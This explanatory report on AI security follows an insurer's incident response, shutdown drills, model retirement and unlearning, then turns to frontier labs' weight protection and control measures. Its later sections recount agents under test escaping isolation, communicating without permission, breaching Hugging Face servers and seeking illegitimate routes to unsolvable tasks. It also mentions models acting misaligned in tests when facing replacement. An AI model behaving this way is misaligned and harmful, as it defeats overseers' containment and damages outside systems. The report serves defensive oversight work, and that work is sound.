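1. **Isolate the assistant.** The security officer makes the database and email server reject its requests, since an instruction to the model to stop might not work. The officer copies the logs and the assistant's memory before anyone restarts it, and claims staff take over the reading.
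2. **Revoke credentials.** The security team cancels the assistant's tokens and its key to the supplier's service. It also replaces any password that appeared in text the assistant read or wrote, because an attacker may have a copy.
3. **Roll back.** Engineers restore the last known good versions of the model, system prompt, document store and memory together. A malicious note in the memory would survive a change of model. They also check whether the older version brings back a weakness that an update had fixed.
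4. **Find the cause.** Investigators replay the suspect document in an isolated copy of the version that failed, with the same memory and settings.
5. **Retest.** Testers repeat the original attack, try variations that the developers haven't seen, and then run the tests for the release gate.

Investigators may have to repeat the replay many times because the model may respond differently each time. If the document works on 2% of attempts, they need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The retest after the repair needs many more, because 149 failures in a row would show only that the success rate is probably below 2%.

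If someone poisoned a fraud classifier by changing its training labels, the security team would revoke the staff login used to make the changes, and the data scientists would restore older weights. The data scientists would have to correct the labels before training a replacement.

The insurer should also know in advance whom to tell. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Legal staff would decide whether the insurer must notify the claimant or a regulator.

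### How quickly organisations can stop an AI system

ISACA surveyed more than 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology, and reported in March 2026 that 56% did not know "how quickly they could immediately halt an AI system" if a security incident required it. Another 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

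The results in Europe were similar. ISACA (2026) found that 59% of respondents did not know how quickly they could stop a system, while 21% could do so within half an hour. The European sample had 681 people, according to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026).

These figures measure what respondents know, not what their organisations can do. A privacy officer may not know how long it takes to halt a system even if the security team has practised doing so. The respondents are also individuals, so the results don't show that 56% of organisations lack a way to stop their systems.

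Other answers suggest that the problem goes beyond respondents' job titles. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Only 12% said it had one and tested it regularly, according to an ISACA blog post. At least 20% of respondents therefore believed they could halt a system within an hour but did not report a regularly tested process.

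The insurer can run a drill to measure how long it takes to halt the assistant, preferably on a Sunday night, when few people are at work. The clock should start when someone reports the problem and stop when the payment tool, database and email server all reject the assistant's requests. Closing the assistant's window on a handler's screen is not enough, because tasks already under way may continue.

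## Retiring models, data and agents securely

A halted assistant can no longer send email, but its credentials, its memory and its copies of claimants' documents still exist. Suppose the insurer replaces the whole claims service after four years (the figures are again illustrative). ETSI's baseline standard then calls for secure deletion of data and configuration details, but the insurer must first find them all.

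Quarterly retraining has produced 16 versions of the fraud classifier. If each training run also saved ten checkpoints, there are 176 files. At 200 megabytes each, they come to about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

### What the claims service leaves behind

The security team should cancel the assistant's permissions first and destroy encryption keys last, because it needs the keys to copy out anything the insurer must keep.

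| Item | Why it remains sensitive | How to check the disposal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief can use them to practise evasion or to test who was in the training data | Search all storage for the hashes in the signing records |
| Checkpoints | They carry the same risks, often in folders with looser access | Compare the training software's list of saved files with what is in storage |
| Fine-tuned descendants | They may inherit memorised data or a backdoor | Follow the provenance records from the parent model to each descendant |
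| Training data | It links photographs of people's property to fraud labels | Search for the recorded hashes, including on laptops and test systems |
| Embeddings (lists of numbers that search software uses to compare passages) | They can reveal what a private document was about | Search the index for known documents and expect no results |
| Caches (temporary copies that speed up a service) | They may hold recent prompts and summaries | Empty them, then look for a known summary |
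| Logs | They may contain medical details and staff names | Search for a sample of claim numbers |
| Backups | They can contain everything above | Try to restore one and expect failure |
| Service accounts | They may still open the claims database | Try every old credential and expect a refusal |
| Keys | They open encrypted copies that everyone has forgotten | Check the key store's log, its backups and any copy that a third party holds |
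| Agent memory | It holds claimants' details and perhaps a planted instruction | Start an isolated copy of the assistant and confirm that it loads no old notes |

A hash search finds only exact copies. It would find a renamed weights file but miss a compressed one, which is why the provenance records matter too.

The insurer should also leave the old service accounts disabled, with an alarm on each, for about 100 days before removing them. The alarm would then go off if a forgotten program that runs once a quarter, or a thief with an old password, tried to log in.

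### Deletion by destroying keys

NIST's current guidance on disposal is SP 800-88 Revision 2, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced a 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, but companies may use it voluntarily. Its July 2025 draft describes three levels of disposal. "Clear" protects against simple data recovery through a device's normal interface. "Purge" defeats even advanced laboratory techniques but may leave the device usable, and "destroy" leaves nothing to reuse.

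Cryptographic erase is a form of purging in which the owner destroys the key to encrypted data and leaves the unreadable data in place. Recovering the data is then as hard as breaking the key or the encryption algorithm, whichever is weaker. Erasure usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the store. In cloud storage, cryptographic erase may be the only workable method, since customers cannot shred a provider's drives.

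The draft sets two important conditions. The data must have been encrypted before it reached the device, because turning on encryption later may leave older, readable copies behind. Every copy of the key must also be erased, including backups. NIST said when it announced the final edition that the new text clarifies when keys managed outside the device are potentially acceptable, so an insurer whose cloud provider manages the keys should read that part closely.

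If the insurer encrypts each claim's documents under a separate key, it can delete a single claim by destroying its key, which makes the documents unreadable in every encrypted backup at once. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so 120,000 claims a year need less than 4 megabytes of keys. However, the key store is also backed up. If those backups are kept for 30 days, the insurer shouldn't tell a claimant that the deletion is complete until 30 days after it destroys the key.

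Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which checks whether the erasure ran properly, from validation, which checks whether it dealt with the sensitive data. If the key store reports that it has destroyed the key to the photograph archive, but a data scientist has an unencrypted export of 20,000 photographs on a laptop, the erasure passes verification but fails validation.

The draft also recommends a certificate for each device, with its serial number, the method, the tool and its version, and the signature of the person who checked the result. The insurer can adapt the certificate for files by recording hashes and key identifiers.

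### Shared weights

Suppose the insurer once gave the classifier to a sister company. The insurer can cancel that company's access to updates and hosted services, but it cannot recall the weights, because the file runs on any suitable computer without contacting the insurer. A contract can require the sister company to delete its copies and sign a statement confirming this, but the insurer has no technical way to check that none are left. Publishing weights is even harder to reverse, since strangers may already have compressed them or fine-tuned them into new models.

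The insurer should therefore treat that version as permanently available to attackers. It should test evasion attacks developed on the old classifier against the new one, especially if both were trained on the same photographs.

### Why the model keeps what the database deletes

Deleting a photograph from the training set doesn't change a classifier that has already learned from it. In a simple form of training, each step moves the weights *w* a short distance η in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch *B* of examples:

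$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t;B_t)$$

A photograph in batch 50 alters the weights at step 50. Every later step builds on those altered weights, so the photograph also affects what the model learns from the photographs that follow. Subtracting the adjustment made at step 50 would leave those later effects in place.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a training record's influence from a model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) divides the methods into exact and inexact. Exact methods remove the influence completely, most obviously by retraining the model without the record. Inexact (or approximate) methods adjust the existing model until its outputs resemble those of a retrained one, which takes much less computation.

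SISA, an exact method, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only the models whose shards contained it. With 20 shards, one request means retraining a twentieth of the system. A batch of 60 requests spread at random would affect about 19 of the 20 shards, so the method saves the most retraining when requests are rare or the insurer handles each one promptly.

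### Recovering "forgotten" postcodes

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether approximate unlearning removes personal data. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model until it reproduced every answer exactly. They then applied five unlearning methods to selected records.

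The forgetting score is the average error in the model's answers, where 0% means that it still gets everything right. One method scored 100% on postcodes because the model produced only nonsense when asked for them. Hu and colleagues then chose the letter or digit to which the model assigned the lowest probability at each step, and recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information. The method had trained the model to avoid the right answers, which made them the least likely outputs, so anyone who knew this could recover them.

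Another method, preference optimisation, trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know". For this method, the researchers allowed only characters that could form a valid answer and chose the most likely.

| Information, after preference optimisation | Forgetting score in the ordinary test | Score after the recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
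| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

For comparison, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the original model again without the selected records, so it had none of them to recover. The same recovery method did not change this model's score for postcodes and social insurance numbers, and changed it only slightly, in either direction, for the other two.

The postcode test covered only five people, with four questions about each. The score counts matching characters, so 97% is not the share of complete postcodes. The attacker also needs the model's internal probabilities, which are available to someone with the weights but not to most customers of a hosted model. The model had memorised every record perfectly, which is unlikely for a document that appears once in a large training set.

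Ordinary prompts may be enough, though. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), four unlearning methods had forgetting scores above 0.91 out of 1. But when a second language model wrote and rewrote attack prompts, using tricks such as role play, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked information, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. The test used 40 questions about two fictional authors. A response counted as a leak if an automated judge scored it above 0.2, so some leaks may be slight. People agreed with the judge in seven of the ten cases they checked.

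The two language-model papers that tested unlearning in other languages disagree. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) found that facts removed in English passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Hindi's own script. Gupta and colleagues found only 2.95% leakage from plain questions in seven languages, including Hindi. The two papers used different models, unlearning methods and measures, and a model can fail Lizzo and Heck's test by behaving differently from one that never saw the facts, even if it does not reveal them. Either way, as Lizzo and Heck argue, testing cannot certify deletion, because nobody can try every way of asking.

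The insurer retrains its own classifier every quarter, so it can leave out deleted photographs and retire the old weights, provided its lawyers accept a wait of up to three months. It cannot retrain the supplier's language model, so it should keep claimants' details in the document store, where they can be deleted, and refuse to let the supplier fine-tune a model on them.

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. Its model keeps a separate memory entry for each training image and unlearns an image by deleting its entry, which takes almost no time. On one standard set of images, the approximate methods used for comparison took between 106 and 1,941 seconds. An ordinary classifier took 175 seconds for each pass through that set, so retraining for 100 passes would take nearly five hours. The new model's shared weights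 also learn from each image, and Laguna and colleagues say their design encourages separation without formally guaranteeing it. Their evidence is that membership inference attacks found little trace of the deleted images.

### Records that the insurer has to keep

Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise system owners to consult privacy and records staff before destroying anything. An insurer usually has to keep claim files for some years, and a lawsuit or investigation may require it to keep more. If a claimant argues that the classifier wrongly flagged her in 2026, the insurer needs the log, the photograph and the version of the weights that scored it. Deleting them would protect her privacy but could destroy the best evidence for her case.

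AI developers may have other reasons to keep old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised a report on each retired model, including an interview with it. One reason was safety, since the prospect of replacement had motivated some Claude models to take misaligned actions in tests. Other reasons were the interests of users and researchers and the models' possible welfare.

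Anthropic calls preserving model weights a low-cost first step that leaves open the possibility of making old models available again. However, attackers could steal a preserved model, and the number of models to protect grows with every release. A preserved model also retains any personal data it memorised. Anthropic's preservation promise covers weights, so it is no reason to keep customers' prompts or logs.

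Separate access rules can reconcile much of the conflict. The insurer might have 60 disputed claims, which four of the 16 classifier versions scored.

| Copy | Who can open it | Permitted use | When the insurer destroys the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed claim files | Records staff, one claim at a time | Legal and audit requests | When the retention period ends |
| Photographs, logs and the four classifier versions for the 60 disputes | A lawyer and a security officer together | The named cases, on an isolated computer | When the last case closes |
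| Other photographs, weights, embeddings and agent memory | Nobody | None | At retirement |

Claims staff and data scientists lose all access on the day the system is retired, but investigators can still reproduce a disputed score. The archive needs new encryption keys, because destroying the old ones would otherwise make the evidence unreadable. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the data, but the archive can still leak, and a claimant with a legal right to deletion is still entitled to it. The lawyers need to decide which material that right covers before the security team archives anything.

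### When the supplier retires the model

A supplier can also retire a model while the insurer still depends on it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has promised to preserve the model's weights, but that does not by itself keep a customer's software working.

Suppose the insurer had built its assistant on Opus 3 and lost normal access that day. The insurer's list of changes that require a full retest already includes a new model, but the supplier sets the deadline for a retirement, so the team may be tempted to switch first and test later. The CISO should log the supplier's notice as a security event, with an owner, a date and a list of everything that depends on the model.

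| Integration | What has to move | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Claims screen and overnight document jobs | The model identifier in each program's settings | Whether any program still calls the old model |
| System prompt | Instructions that staff wrote around the old model's habits | All attack scenarios; usefulness |
| Database and email tools | The descriptions that tell the model how to use them | Permissions; attacks aimed at each tool |
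| Software that reads the assistant's output | Rules for finding amounts and dates | Missing, misplaced and extra fields |
| Filters and canary tests | Thresholds based on the old model's behaviour | False alarms; detection of planted failures |
| Attack tests that use the old model as a judge | The judge | Agreement with people's verdicts |
| Incident plan | The version named for rollback | A drill that restores the new fallback |

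The last row is easy to overlook. If the incident plan relies on returning to Opus 3 when a newer model misbehaves, retiring Opus 3 removes the insurer's fallback even if the live service already uses another model. The insurer also has to rebuild its document index if the supplier retires the embedding model, because embeddings from different models generally aren't comparable.

Some software automatically redirects requests from a retired model to a newer one. The service would then keep running, possibly without anyone noticing that an unvalidated model was reading medical reports. The insurer should configure its own software to refuse any model without a signed release record, and have staff read documents by hand until a model has one.

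The supplier may still hold material that the insurer could overlook, such as stored prompts, cached documents and any model version fine-tuned for the insurer. The insurer should ask for a deletion date and written confirmation for each, and cancel its old access keys once the last program has moved.

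## Security leadership at companies that train frontier models

The insurer has no copy of the language model behind its assistant, so the supplier's security chief is responsible for protecting the model file. A security chief's work at a laboratory (a company that trains frontier models, the most capable ones) differs from the same job at the insurer.

A frontier model's weights are the developer's main asset. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or logs. Likely thieves include foreign states, which can spend more and wait longer than a fraud ring. The developer can't simply cut off access to the weights, because researchers need to load, alter and inspect them.

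Testing whether a model can break into computers is itself hazardous, because testers often switch off the safeguards used in customers' versions and let the model try. In 2026, models under test at several laboratories reached other organisations' systems.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. It identifies 38 distinct ways an attacker could reach the weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists nine categories of attack, beginning with running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials.

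The report also estimates how feasible each route would be for different attackers. These range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with a preliminary set of measures that should roughly achieve each one.

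Unlike a plain list of controls, this scale ties a laboratory's controls to the attackers it needs to withstand. However, the higher levels are hard to test because they involve attempted theft by hostile intelligence services, which a laboratory cannot hire to test its defences.

Nevo and colleagues emphasize limiting access to model weights and hardening the remaining routes against theft most. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that they doubted whether current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

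The size of a model's weights helps the defender because large files take longer to steal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so its weights fill 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabyte a second, a thief could copy them over the network in 33 minutes. If the laboratory limits outbound traffic to 1 megabyte a second, the same theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone who carries out a storage drive.

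It also does little to protect knowledge of how to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to this knowledge, with 44 attack routes and another five levels. The knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. RAND says the measures at the lower levels resemble good practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but this is a cautious guess that an audit would need to confirm.

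### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them, and uses controls such as multi-person approval. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and restricts outbound connections by default wherever models run. Its outside assurance comes partly from SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether controls worked over a period of time, and from ISO 27001 certification of its security management.

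The framework lists controls but doesn't specify a RAND security level, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI expects to withstand attacks by a criminal gang or an intelligence service. The audits don't show this either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that the April 2025 version is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards do not address the level of assurance. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

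OpenAI has since become more specific about containment. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company says it trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also says that teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the training environment.

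Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a security goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes more concrete measures. The company has set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It has also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it doesn't say how many still have access, which an outsider would need to know to judge the reduction.

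Outsiders can check few of these claims. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government bodies tested some of the company's safeguards. But much of what the public knows about failures comes from the developers. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that filters against help with biological weapons had been missing from some of its work for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026.

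### Copying a model through its public interface

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it covertly with another company's model, against that company's terms, is a form of model extraction.

Anthropic made three large accusations in 2026. The first is in its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It made the second in a June letter to two US senators, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The third accompanied its September threat report, and the news site of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported the volumes.

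| Accusation | Accused | Period of activity | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 |

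The last two periods overlap, so adding their totals could count some exchanges twice.

The June figures work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy office worker could match. A limit on each account's queries would therefore have done little, and the developer would have had to recognise that thousands of accounts were working together. In the September case, if about 3,500 accounts produced all of the nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak, each would have averaged roughly 850, which is much easier to notice.

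Anthropic counted and attributed the exchanges itself, and it competes with the companies it accused. Alibaba denied the June allegation, according to a timeline in ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date*, a weak source because it is a news aggregator's page. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* notes that Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of coordinated copying in February. Similar complaints from three developers make it more credible that the practice occurs, but the developers share a commercial interest, and the complaints from Google and OpenAI don't confirm Anthropic's counts.

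In one of the September allegations, Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude to collect its answers. If that is right, ordinary people who used one company's chatbot had their text sent to another company. An insurer could ask its own supplier whether it passes claim documents through another company's model.

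In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new defences had cut the data that copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure is based on the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted, meaning the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. A 90% cut leaves copiers with ten times as much data as a 99% cut. Anthropic can also count only the copying it detects, so the defences would look better than they are if copiers moved to accounts it hasn't identified.

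### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later.

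The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the events did not affect its own customers' data.

Anthropic then reviewed its records and, on 30 July, reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems because an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own tests in August. Axios reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

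The agents that breached Hugging Face had shown warning signs at OpenAI in late May, when an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected service and cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant the earlier observations were. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats this as the central lesson.

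The design of the test also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that couldn't succeed legitimately kept looking for other ways to succeed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, verify the isolation before each evaluation, and stop any run that goes out of scope. A security chief who reviewed only the network settings would miss unsolvable challenges.

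OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the July tests. When the company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates how well the monitors would have worked during the tests, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve their detection of such behaviour.

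An incident in September is better evidence. A configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection was much faster than in July, although containment had failed again.

### Training that waited for security

The companies held back several kinds of work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's August post describe most of them. Reinforcement learning, as used in the table, is training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

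| Company and time | Work held back | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to reinforcement-learning environments, for about a month | Owners repaired faulty environments; reviewers certified them again |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | A check of each workload |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | External cybersecurity evaluations | New isolation and monitoring practices |
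| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | A new monitor; some environments also needed manual review |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier training run | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, August | Astra workloads below the new security standard | A move to environments that met it |

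OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to Astra because it had concluded in early August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, when the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after the September incident and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

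Anthropic made its largest transfer of staff before the July incidents. In early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, along with some researchers from training teams, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before it returned to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

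That effort was expensive and probably worthwhile, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside testers ran. Adding security engineers doesn't protect an activity that is outside the security team's scope. Anthropic acknowledges the gap. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews afterwards on a sample of the records.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies considerably by workload. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a dollar figure for its delays in these posts.

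### Who can stop a training run

These pauses made training schedules depend partly on security requirements. At OpenAI, a run could resume only once its researchers were ready and its environment met the security standard. Moving to an environment that did could take weeks.

Security staff also gained a role in emergency decisions. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

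*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI added in November. Each research job receives an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or an automated monitor terminates a job, the software stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. Each research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the work is safe enough to proceed.

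The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern, and responders then had another 30 minutes. A human decision could therefore come an hour after the first sign, although an automated stop could be much faster. Stopping a model's output also can't reverse what the model has already done.

There is much less evidence about who wins a disagreement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the CISO among several people who may propose changes to it, while the legal department oversees the process. The framework includes no stated CISO veto over training runs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In an August post, OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who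 can stop a run or approve restarting it" but didn't name those people.

Anthropic says its security effort in April took priority over other work, including research, "where necessary". It doesn't say who decided what was necessary, or whether the security chief could overrule the head of research. Executives may have lent the security team their own authority for a few months and could later withdraw it.

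METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies commonly include a commitment to halt development until safeguards are ready. Somebody must have the power to invoke that commitment. The best evidence that a CISO has this power would be a case in which one stopped a training run that research leaders wanted to continue. The companies describe the pauses as company decisions, so their accounts don't show whether this has happened. It is reasonable to conclude that security can now delay training at both companies, but not that the CISO has the final say.

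The outside investigation of the July incident barely addressed this question. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warning signs in May, the first response to the outage, or the decisions in late July about what to pause, which would reveal more about authority inside the company.

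Rules on confidential information can make outside review harder. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on such information, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which cites the Associated Press. One of them said the company had given his communications with METR as the reason, and that such contact was part of his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. The public facts don't establish who is right. A laboratory needs to protect its training methods from insiders, but the people who enforce that protection should not alone decide what an independent investigator may learn.

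### Duties from outside

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a chapter on safety and security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company follows the code, including how it protects covered models against cyberattack. OpenAI has committed to assessing the framework at least every 12 months and correcting any failure to comply with the code. Every six months, it also decides whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. An update may be due sooner if further training changes a model's abilities or a serious incident occurs.

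The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes, while a US company in the group is responsible for compliance with California's law on frontier AI. A security chief may therefore have to explain the same incident to two sets of people under different rules. OpenAI's plan for AI safety incidents includes checking which authorities the company must notify and by when.

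Most of this evidence still comes from the developer. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. An audit would be most useful if it covered decisions as well as controls. For each serious alert, the auditor could compare the time of the first warning with the time the run stopped, then check who approved the restart and whether the security chief objected.
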